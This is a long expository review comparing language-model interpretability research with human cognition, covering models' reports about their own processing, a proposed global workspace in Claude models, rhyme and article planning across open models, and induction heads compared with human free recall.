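| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained (best version) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Li and colleagues interpret the target model's lead over Qwen and the much larger Llama as privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, did as well as the target. By Song and colleagues' standard, the advantage comes from similar internal representations rather than from being the same model. The descriptions also cover only what activates a feature, not how the model reached an answer.

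### Reporting the reasons for a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to Nisbett and Wilson's question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 fictional characters. One character, for example, always chose between flats. Each character gave random weights from −100 to +100 to five attributes, such as a flat's ceiling height. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. The researchers used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked the model in a separate conversation how heavily it weighed each attribute.

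| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and they couldn't have inferred them from choices in the same conversation either. The design also avoids Smith and Miller's objection, since it compares each model's reports with that model's own behaviour. Training on reports for half of the characters improved reports for the other half, and also improved reports of preferences the models already had.

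Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection. Learning the choices may also have taught the models a matching self-description, without giving them any ability to inspect how they choose. Even so, the result limits how widely the explanation of the false carry applies. A model can learn to do something separately from learning to describe it, but here training on the choices alone also produced fairly accurate descriptions.

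### Descriptions that pass the wrong test

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, translate a model's activity into English. One copy of the model turns an activity vector into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from that description. The score is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

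so 0 is no better than the guess and 1 is perfect. Versions for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can score well without being a true explanation. To rebuild the activity for Texas, the second copy needs a description that identifies Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" could work equally well, though only the first gives a clue to how the model reached "Austin". A false claim about what the activity does could also score well if its wording produced roughly the same vector.

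The developers' checks partly support this. Removing true claims about the input text from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the topic did more harm than removing unrelated false claims. The rate of invented details didn't fall during training. These checks covered claims about the text, not about the model's processing, and Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments. Their argument shows that a good score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, but it doesn't show that most of the explanations are wrong. The carry explanation has the same weakness, because the training that produced it rewarded the model for sounding like other explanations rather than for describing the circuit accurately.

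### A global workspace

Global workspace theory offers an explanation for why people can report only some of their processing. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness. In his theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all the processors, including those that produce speech. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory based on neurons with long-range connections.

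In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic claimed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar to a global workspace develops in Claude models. They calculated how a small change in activity at each layer affects the tokens a model produces, immediately or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a direction for each token that represents the model's readiness to produce it. Combinations of a few of these directions make up what they call the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activity at any layer. They then tested whether the J-space behaves like a workspace, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

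| Signature in people | Test in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People can report the contents | Swap a concept the model has chosen, inside or outside the J-space | The new concept reached the top five answers in 59% of trials inside, 5% outside |
| People can call them to mind | Ask the model to think of citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" appeared in the J-space but not in the text |
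| Reasoning uses them | Swap "spider" for "ant" when asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has | The answer changed from 8 to 6, and 70% of such swaps worked |
| Many processes can use them | Make the same swap, such as France for China, across different questions | 76 of 192 swaps gave the matching new answer |
| Automatic processing doesn't need them | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model reads Spanish | It named a French author when asked for one, but continued the passage in Spanish |
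| They enter suddenly | Blend two country names in the input | From about 38% of the way up the layers, activity settled sharply on one country |
| Capacity is small | Count the active directions | About 25 words at a time |

The first result follows partly from the researchers' choice to define the J-space by its effect on output. The other results are more informative, especially the one from the Spanish passage, where the model could report the same information but didn't need it to write fluently.

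Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark but consider the case for ignition, or sudden entry into the workspace, incomplete. In people, the same stimulus at the threshold of awareness sometimes triggers widespread, sustained activity after about a quarter of a second and sometimes fades. In the model, the split between the two countries appeared across different sentences rather than across repeats of the same one. Activity outside the J-space also switched fairly sharply, so the effect isn't specific to the workspace.

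Capacity is also hard to compare, because several of the model's 25 words may describe one idea. Later analyses put the number of coherent ideas at around six, while people hold about three or four items in working memory. A clearer difference is that loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace, while a forward pass has no loops. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers, and the text the model writes, may partly make up for the missing loops. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors like those in the theory, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

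### Whether the false explanations have the same cause

Dehaene and Naccache compare the false carry with choice blindness and suggest that the J-space has limited access to how the model adds. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space of Claude Opus 4.5 contained 21, then 42, then 49, so a model can have intermediate totals ready to report. But swapping number words often failed. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the method doesn't find the right directions for them.

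When people and the model explain their processing falsely, both seem to fall back on a standard account of how the task is done. People draw this account from general beliefs, and the model from explanations in its training text. The second-graders' reports suggest that people may do this when they found a method without words. The children had learned to add and subtract from lessons that put the steps into words, but they found the shortcut without words, and the shortcut was what they failed to report. Claude 3.5 Haiku found its whole method of adding without words.

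It is less clear whether models and people leave the real process out of their reports for the same reason. The model may be unable to put its rough estimate into words, as people are with unconscious processing. Or it may be able to report the estimate but not use it when writing the explanation. Researchers could test this by looking for "near 92" in the J-space during the sum, then changing the estimate and checking whether the model's explanation changes too.

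## Planning words ahead in text and in speech

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in one forward pass, but it needs a pass for every token in a line of verse, and the rhyming word comes last. A writer could put down whatever makes sense and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or choose a rhyme early and build the line towards it. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so the finished poem doesn't show which one the writer used. The same question arises on a smaller scale in ordinary speech, because an English speaker has to know something about the next word to choose between "a" and "an".

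### What counts as a plan

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a model internally represents a later word, and that representation causes the model to produce the word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to choose words that lead up to that word. They count a model as planning only if it does both.

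In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

Several earlier studies looked only for signs of a future word in a model's activity. Finding such signs doesn't establish that the model plans ahead, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. For example, a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on only adds 2 at each step, but anyone who can read its current number can predict all the later ones.

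Hanna and Ameisen used children's stories to test whether models plan words ahead. They gave models an opening sentence and asked for a second one that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer, where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tried, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. The rest of the prompt was unchanged, so a model might have kept a plan at other positions. But the stories also showed little sign of preparation. One introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

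### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find improvisation, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the end of the line. Instead, the attribution graph led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line:

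1. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, switch on features for the rhyming sound.
2. At the line break, the sound features switch on features for words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Partway through the second line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help to produce the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features promote the word "rabbit" itself.

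The effect on the final word is forward planning, and the effect on "like" is backward planning. Interventions supported both. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which ends with a different word and doesn't use "like". They also suppressed both candidate words and injected a feature for "green" at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

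They then injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This doesn't rhyme, so the injected feature overrode the rhyme rather than just adding another candidate word.

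The 70% figure measures forward planning and is weaker evidence of how often the rest of the line prepared for the word. The meadow leads naturally to "green", but in a poem about a bot named Claude the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing leads to that word. One line with "rabbit" injected ended in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

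Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may sometimes improvise. Anthropic has not released the model's parameters, so outside researchers can't test these explanations and have looked for the same mechanism in open models instead.

### Couplets in open models

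The broadest claim comes from Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, using a simple form of steering. To move a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", they recorded its activity at the end of many first lines with each rhyme and calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

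The researchers added the steering vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme did without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the model's second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model still tends to choose a word that rhymes with "brick" when it sees only "And stood for years, enduring every", those words must favour that rhyme. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written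 while the model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme at a similar rate. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this kind is universal in language models with at least one billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen found less evidence of planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. In the bigger models, they used transcoders to find a circuit that is active mostly late in the second line. Features that detect the approaching end of the line make attention heads copy the rhyming sound from the end of the first line, which makes words with that sound more likely. When the researchers activated these features early in a line, the models rhymed too soon, sometimes several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

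The researchers also steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. The researchers removed the last word from a model's original line and from the line it wrote under steering, then had the model complete each one while they kept steering towards the new rhyme. It was equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either line.

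Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where models store information about a coming rhyme. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme word much better than a probe at the first word of the next line. Ma and Rui then patched activity between prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear", and measured how often the model's rhyme changed to match.

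At the line break, the patch worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where its success rate peaked at 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78) in layer 33. Patching the last word worked well in this model's early layers but lost its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer from the last word to the line break. In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where the probes had succeeded, patching the line break had almost no effect, and the model kept using the rhyme word from the first line.

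The most recent test, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), also had the most negative result. It used seven combinations of an open model and a set of transcoders, and injected features for particular words at the line break, as Lindsey and colleagues had done. The rhyme never changed to match the injected word, under any of six ways of counting. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines, but it was the first word in 1,540 of them.

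### How far the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Intervention | Main result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for one word, at the line break | The word ended the line in 70% of cases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1–32 billion parameters | Average difference between two rhymes, at the last word or line break | The rhyme changed in all models, and earlier words favoured it |
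| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6–14 billion | Features for a rhyming sound, at the end of the first line | The rhyme changed in larger models, but earlier words didn't favour it |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6–70 billion | All activity at one token, at the last word or line break | The line break mattered only in Gemma-3-27B |
| *Planning or Improvisation?* | Seven model–transcoder combinations | Features for one word, at the line break | The rhyme never changed |

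Much of the disagreement is about what to call planning. Maar and colleagues count the last word of the first line as a place where a model can hold a plan. Ma and Rui's definition of a planning site would also cover that word, but they describe a model that relies on it as conditioning on the rhyme word, and they base their conclusions on whether a site forms at the line break. The measurements agree for the models that both studies tested, with both finding that Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and that the Qwen3 and Llama models don't. Ma and Rui also repeated their main comparison with steering instead of patching and got the same pattern, so the choice between those methods explains little of the disagreement. They did not test Gemma 2 9B, the other model in which Maar and colleagues found a strong effect.

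The line break seems a better place to test for forward planning than the last word of the first line, "fright". The model's activity at "fright" has to represent how the word sounds, so changing it is much like changing the prompt. A model that improvised the second line and looked back only when it needed a rhyme would also respond to that change. Steering at the last word therefore can't distinguish planning from improvisation, and the claim that planning is universal depends on the test with the missing word.

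That test is more lenient than the one Hanna and Ameisen used. Suppose the words of a line raise the chance of the right rhyme from 5% to 15% when the first line is hidden from the model (both numbers are invented). Maar and colleagues would count this as backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and steered the model towards the new rhyme in both conditions. The steering may have been strong enough to hide a small contribution from the words in between. Their set of rhyme features was also incomplete, because their search favoured precision over finding every feature. The missing-word test, however, may detect a poem's topic as well as a plan. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about the night sky, and a second line on the same subject could lead to one of those words without any planning for sound.

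How specific the target is also matters. A vector for a whole family of rhymes lets the model choose any word that fits, while a feature for "green" targets one word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards the single words "light" or "night", they changed the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. This makes the complete failure in *Planning or Improvisation?* less surprising, though the transcoders may also have contributed, since the strength of the features' effects varied by six orders of magnitude from one set of transcoders to another.

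Models also differ in how they plan rhymes. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to either the last word or the line break, the model could still plan its rhyme, but it could not when they blocked both. Most open models appear to use only the last word. So far, only Claude 3.5 Haiku has shown clear signs of choosing one particular word at the line break and shaping a whole line to reach it, and only in some poems.

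Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning develops at smaller scales than backward planning, and they suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage backward planning. During training, the model predicts each token of an existing text. If it fails to prepare for a later word, the text still supplies the right words leading up to it. A model that trains on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, so it might learn to plan more. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in models with additional training to follow instructions, which fits this idea but doesn't test it directly.

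### How people plan what they say

Psychologists usually describe speech production as a series of stages, in an account that Willem Levelt set out in 1989 and later developed with Ardi Roelofs and Antje Meyer. The speaker first forms a message, an idea of what to say that is not yet in words, and then selects words that fit it, along with their grammatical properties. The speaker then retrieves the sounds of each word and articulates them. Indefrey and Levelt (2004) estimated that people naming a single picture have recognised the concept after about 175 milliseconds, selected the word by 250 and begun to speak at about 600.

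In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person has selected a word but can't retrieve its sounds. Vigliocco and colleagues (1997) found that Italian speakers in this state could often still report whether the missing noun was masculine or feminine, so retrieving a word's grammar and retrieving its sounds are separate steps.

Slips of the tongue show how far ahead speakers plan their words and sounds. In the 1970s, Merrill Garrett pointed out that when speakers swap two whole words, the words are usually the same part of speech and often come from different phrases, as in "she put the fridge in the milk" (an invented example). Swapped sounds usually come from neighbouring words, as in "heft lemisphere" for "left hemisphere". To swap whole words this way, a speaker must have selected the later word several words early. The sound swaps suggest that people prepare sounds over a much shorter stretch.

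Eye movements provide similar evidence. Griffin and Bock (2000) tracked the gaze of people describing simple scenes and found that they looked at each thing a little less than a second before naming it. The speakers had understood the whole event before they began to speak, but prepared most of the words as they went.

How far ahead speakers plan depends partly on time pressure. In *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, Ferreira and Swets (2002) had people work out sums and give the result in a sentence, with the number either at the beginning ("58 is the answer") or at the end ("The answer is 58"). Without time pressure, harder sums delayed the start of the sentence by about the same amount in both cases, so the speakers evidently worked out the number before they began speaking, even when three other words came first. Under a deadline, people started sooner, and harder sums also made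 the sentence itself take longer because they were still calculating as they spoke.

A language model has no such choice, because every forward pass produces a token. If its developers allow it to reason before answering, it can draft possible rhymes in writing, but the plan is then part of the text. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning, and use "implicit planning" for planning that takes place only in the model's internal activity. Without written reasoning, the model is always in something like the deadline condition. People, by contrast, can stretch a word or pause when they need more time. Fox Tree and Clark (1997) found that speakers often pronounce "the" as "thee" when they are having trouble with what comes next.

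### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Couplets are a poor match for everyday speech because people seldom plan the last word of a sentence for its sound. The choice between "a" and "an" allows a closer comparison. To produce "an accountant", a person or a model needs information about "accountant" before producing "an".

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and measured how often they produced "an" when the word being described required it. The 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did so less often, and the two smallest always chose "a", the more common article.

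In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting are active at the word "is", before the article, and they switch on features that promote "an". Removing the planning features lowered the model's probability of a correct "an". Multiplying the same features by five in cases where a model had failed raised the probability, even in the two mid-sized models. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to produce by default.

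The model might instead write "an accountant" without planning, by treating the phrase as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen address this possibility with sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on a number that comes later. A model is much less likely to have memorised "is 1" as a unit, yet the larger models choose the right verb and have features for the number. The small models can produce text like "there are 1 dog" because, although they can work out the number, they don't use it in time to choose the verb.

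The ability to plan words ahead doesn't extend to every language. Spanish nouns take "el" or "la" according to gender, but even the best Qwen3 model got "la" right at most 60% of the time, and the researchers found few planning features. In Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, swapping the features that represent two planned nouns gave the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases.

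Maar and colleagues got a similar result for English in all 23 of their models, including some as small as the ones that always chose "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's study. When they steered activity at the end of a question so that the answer changed from, say, "an eye" to "a heart", the article shifted as well. But the two studies used different measures, and a model can give "an" slightly more probability when the upcoming noun starts with a vowel and still choose "a" every time. Maar and colleagues also showed each model an example of both articles before the question.

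A changed article could cause the noun to change, rather than result from a plan for that noun. Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B using questions with numerical answers. For the question "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", steering made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the answer, the model never continued with "1", so the steering must have affected the number directly. Across the test questions, however, steering changed a 3 to a 1 only about 9% of the time.

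People also choose between "a" and "an" after they know something about the noun, and slips of the tongue show that they choose late, once the sounds that come next are in place. Victoria Fromkin recorded a speaker who meant to say "an eating marathon" and said "a meeting arathon". The "m" moved to the wrong word, and the article changed to match. If the speaker had fixed the article when selecting the words, it would have stayed "an".

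A noun can affect how quickly people say a phrase even when it doesn't determine the article. Spalek, Bock and Schriefers (2010) found that people are quicker to say "a purple giraffe" than "a purple elephant". Both phrases take "a" because "purple" comes next, but "elephant" on its own would take "an", and that seems to interfere. Speakers must have retrieved at least part of the sound of "elephant", the third word, before they began the phrase.

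Qwen3-14B and people therefore go through the main steps in the same order, representing the noun before choosing the form of the article. It is less clear whether they use the same representations. Hanna and Ameisen's planning features include some for "accountant" in general and some that promote "acc", the first letters of the word. The second kind could carry information about the opening vowel, but the researchers removed or boosted all the planning features together, so the results don't show whether the choice of "an" depends on that information. The model could instead have learned separately that "accountant", "engineer" and "artist" go with "an". Testing the phrase "a purple elephant" would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the model links the noun directly to the article, the "elephant" features should raise the probability of "an" even though "purple" comes between them,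 but if it tracks the next sound, they should not.

### Rhymes that people write

Some poets say that they work backwards from a rhyme. In "The Philosophy of Composition" (1846), Edgar Allan Poe claimed that he chose "Nevermore", the refrain of "The Raven", for its sound and only then looked for a reason to repeat it. If so, he planned the whole poem backwards from its refrain. But Poe wrote the essay after the poem had made him famous, and people's explanations after the fact of how they reached a result are often unreliable.

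Brain scans don't depend on what people remember. Liu and colleagues (2012) scanned freestyle rappers while they improvised and while they performed memorised lyrics. During improvisation, activity rose in the medial prefrontal cortex, which the researchers link to motivation and spontaneous action, and fell in lateral areas involved in deliberate control. These results don't show whether a rapper picks the rhyme before starting the line or finds it at the last moment.

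## Recalling earlier text and human episodic memory

When most open models finish a couplet, their attention heads attend to the end of the first line for the rhyme. Models can also use an earlier mention of "Professor Okafor" in an article to predict "Okafor" the next time they read "Professor". Attention heads called induction heads do this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Some researchers compare them with human episodic memory, the memory for particular events, because remembering one moment of an event tends to bring back the moments that came next.

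### How an induction head works

Take the sequence "lamp river coat moon lamp river". The words have no obvious connection, so only the earlier part of the sequence suggests that "coat" comes next. Two attention heads in different layers can work this out:

1. At "coat", a previous-token head copies in information about the word before it. That position now carries a mark meaning "comes after river".
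2. At the second "river", an induction head in a later layer compares the current word with the marks on earlier positions and attends to "coat".
3. The induction head copies "coat" into the residual stream at the second "river", which raises the score of "coat" as the next token.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) also describes a circuit that works by position. At the second "river", one head finds the first "river" and retrieves its position, 2. The induction head then attends to the next position, 3. Earlier researchers had found both circuits in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs.

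Two scores measure how closely a head follows this pattern. The matching score covers where the head attends:

matching score = attention to tokens that followed an earlier match / all attention

It runs from 0 to 1. The copying score covers what the head does with the token it attends to. It uses the matrix that converts an attended token into changes in the scores for the next token:

copying score = sum of the matrix's eigenvalues / sum of their absolute values

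Positive eigenvalues mean that attending to certain tokens raises the scores of those same tokens. Eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 (invented numbers) would give (3 + 2 − 1)/(3 + 2 + 1), or 0.67. An ideal induction head scores 1 on both measures.

### How people recall a list

In a free recall experiment, people see a list of words, one every few seconds, and then recall as many as they can in any order. According to *RECAPP-XPR*, they remember more words from the beginning and end of the list than from the middle. They also tend to recall neighbouring words one after the other, which psychologists call the contiguity effect. They move forward through the list more often than backward. *Time is of the essence* notes that this clustering often appears regardless of the length of the list, the word people start with, or their age.

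Psychologists describe each step from one recalled word to the next by its lag. Going from the fifth word to the sixth is a lag of +1, and going from the fifth to the third is −2. They then plot the conditional response probability:

probability at a lag = steps people took with that lag / times they could have taken such a step

The curve usually peaks at +1 and falls on both sides, more steeply on the backward side. Ji-An and colleagues reproduce data from 171 people, in which the best performers had a sharper peak and a stronger forward bias than the rest.

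### The context maintenance and retrieval model

Sean Polyn, Kenneth Norman and Michael Kahana proposed the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model in 2009. It explains the curve with a mental context that drifts as each word arrives:

new context = ρ × old context + β × context that the current word brings in

β sets how fast the context drifts, and ρ keeps the context vector at a constant length. If β is 0.6 and all the words are different, ρ is 0.8. A word then contributes 0.6 to the context when it appears, 0.48 after one more word and about 0.38 after two.

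During study, the model links each word to the context just before it. During recall, a word brings back a mixture of that study context and the context it had before the experiment, which in the simplest version is the word's own identity. The parameter γ sets the share that comes from the study context. The model then compares the updated context with the one linked to each word on the list, and the word with the closest match is the most likely to be recalled next. A temperature parameter sets how often that word is recalled. β can differ between study and recall.

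Suppose a person has just recalled the third of five words. With β at 0.6 during study and 1 during recall, the other words match the new context as follows:

| Word | Lag | Own identity only (γ = 0) | Study context only (γ = 1) | Equal mixture (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Second | −1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | +1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Fifth | +2 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

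The context in which a word was studied matches its neighbours on both sides equally well, which produces the contiguity effect. The forward bias comes from the word's own identity, because the word became part of the context only for the words after it.

If β is 1 in both phases and γ is 0, each context contains only the latest word, and the model recalls the list in its original order, as an ideal induction head would.

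### Fitting the memory model to attention heads

Ji-An and colleagues showed that the CMR equations have the same form as a pair of attention heads. One lookup goes from a word to the context in which it was studied, and another goes from the updated context to the next word. This closely resembles the position circuit, with a context in place of a position. It is less like the circuit with a previous-token head, because that circuit never retrieves where "river" occurred. CMR builds its context one word at a time, whereas a transformer gives every token its position in advance. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that deeper models might build up a similar context in the residual stream, but they didn't test this.

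They compared CMR with attention heads in 12 models: GPT-2 Small, eight Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model read 100 common tokens in random order, twice. For each head, the researchers averaged its attention scores at lags from −5 to +5 around the earlier copy of the current token, then found the CMR parameters that came closest to this curve. They measured the fit with

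CMR distance = average of (CMR value − attention score)² / variance of the attention scores

The 20 heads with the highest matching scores had an average distance of 0.11. Heads that fitted well (a distance below 0.5) were most common in the middle and late layers. Some of these mainly attend to the earlier copy of the current token, so they aren't induction heads in the usual sense.

The Pythia models' developers saved copies of them throughout training, which let Ji-An and colleagues follow the heads as they formed. In the heads with the highest matching scores, β rose early in training, while the models quickly got better at predicting the repeated list. β ended in a range similar to estimates from human studies.

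CMR can reproduce an ideal induction head exactly, so a good fit is less surprising than it looks. Any rule that finds a match and copies the next token will produce a peak at a lag of +1 and a forward bias. Only the raised scores at other nearby lags suggest something like a drifting context, and an imprecise search by position could produce those too.

Ji-An and colleagues compared CMR with a bell curve that had the same number of parameters, and the bell curve's distance was about 1.0. But if the variance in the formula is the variance across lags, a flat line would also score about 1. A narrow bell curve centred on a lag of +1 should fit a sharp peak much better than a flat line does, so the comparison may not have been fair.

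The analysis also used attention scores from before the step that turns them into weights, which magnifies differences between them. A token that scores 4 points higher than another gets about 55 times its weight. A head whose scores form a gradual, human-like curve may therefore still take nearly all its information from one token.

### A sharper peak than people's

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured models' predictions rather than where their heads attend. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle, and averaged the probability of each possible next word over 5,000 random orders.

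Five of the eight models had a clear peak at a lag of +1. Base Mistral was most likely to repeat the same word, and both Llama models had nearly flat curves. In people, the most likely lag is +1, then −1, followed by +2 and −2. None of the models showed this gradual decline on both sides, and Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the sharp peak may be specific to transformers.

They then ablated heads, starting with those that had the highest induction scores, a measure much like the matching score. For comparison, they also ablated random heads from outside the top 300. In the instruction-tuned models, the probability of the word at +1 changed as follows:

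| Model | 1 random head ablated | 100 induction heads ablated | 100 random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

Most of these probabilities are small, given that a random guess among 500 words would be right 0.2% of the time. One repeated word is only slight evidence that the rest of the list will follow.

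Copying was much stronger when the prompt made the task clear. Bajaj and colleagues gave models examples of 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, and then a new list to reproduce. The instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models moved to the correct next letter 98% and 97% of the time. Ablating 50 induction heads reduced these rates to 28% and 0%, while ablating 50 random heads resulted in rates of 90% and 100%.

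The other comparisons were less clear. Ablating 100 random heads hurt the instruction-tuned Qwen model at least as much as ablating 100 induction heads. In base Llama with 25 heads ablated, the scores were 46% and 54%. Most heads within a model also had similar induction scores, so the top-ranked heads may not be a distinct group. The experiments are good evidence that these heads help models to copy in order, but weaker evidence that other heads don't.

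### Exact memory and forgetting

A transformer can attend to a word hundreds of tokens back as easily as to the last one. Human memory fades roughly as a power law, in proportion to *t*^−*d*, where *t* is the time since a person saw something and *d* is the rate of decay. If *d* were 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), the strength of a memory would halve each time *t* quadrupled.

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, compared how well people and GPT-2 Small predict repeated text. They showed 100 people passages from spoken stories, one word at a time, and sometimes asked them to guess the next word. They repeated each passage up to three times. For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy across words was 0.87 on the first reading, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each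 time, while the model was close to perfect after one reading.

The researchers then added a power-law bias to the heads in one layer so that the model's attention favoured recent words. They fitted the bias to people's guesses on one passage and tested it on the other four. In layer 6, where induction-like attention first becomes strong, the bias raised the correlation on repeated readings by about 0.2 and lowered it on first readings by only 0.03. It also increased the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, by more than 40% on ordinary stories. The correlation improved most when the bias was in layer 9, and perplexity rose by only about 15%.

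The bias helped at least slightly in every layer, including those before induction-like attention appears, so induction heads may not be the only cause of the model's superhuman recall. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) gives near-perfect memory for earlier words as one of two reasons models' predictions are becoming less like people's.

Forgetting also helps explain the shape of the human curve. Under CMR, attending to several neighbours is useful when memory is unreliable. If a person has forgotten the next word on the list, the context can still help them recall the one after it. A language model can still access the next word, so this safeguard is much less useful to it, even if some of its attention heads have a similar curve.

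### Evidence from the brain

Brain recordings support CMR's claim that recalling a word brings back the context in which a person studied it. *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans* describes recordings that Manning and colleagues made from the surface of the brain. When people remembered a word, activity associated with its neighbours on the list returned, and it resembled the activity for nearby words more than for distant ones. Yaffe and colleagues found that when people remembered which words belonged together, a slowly changing pattern from the study phase returned. These results are correlations, so they don't prove that the returning pattern causes the next word to come to mind.

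Brain injuries provide causal evidence, though it is less specific. In 1957, Scoville and Milner described patients who had temporal lobe surgery, including H.M., whose free recall was severely impaired afterwards. *Reduced temporal organization of narrative recall in adults* cites later studies that found a weaker contiguity effect in people with amnesia. This suggests that the hippocampus is involved in retrieving context. But contiguity is hard to measure in patients who recall only a few words, because they make few transitions from one word to the next.

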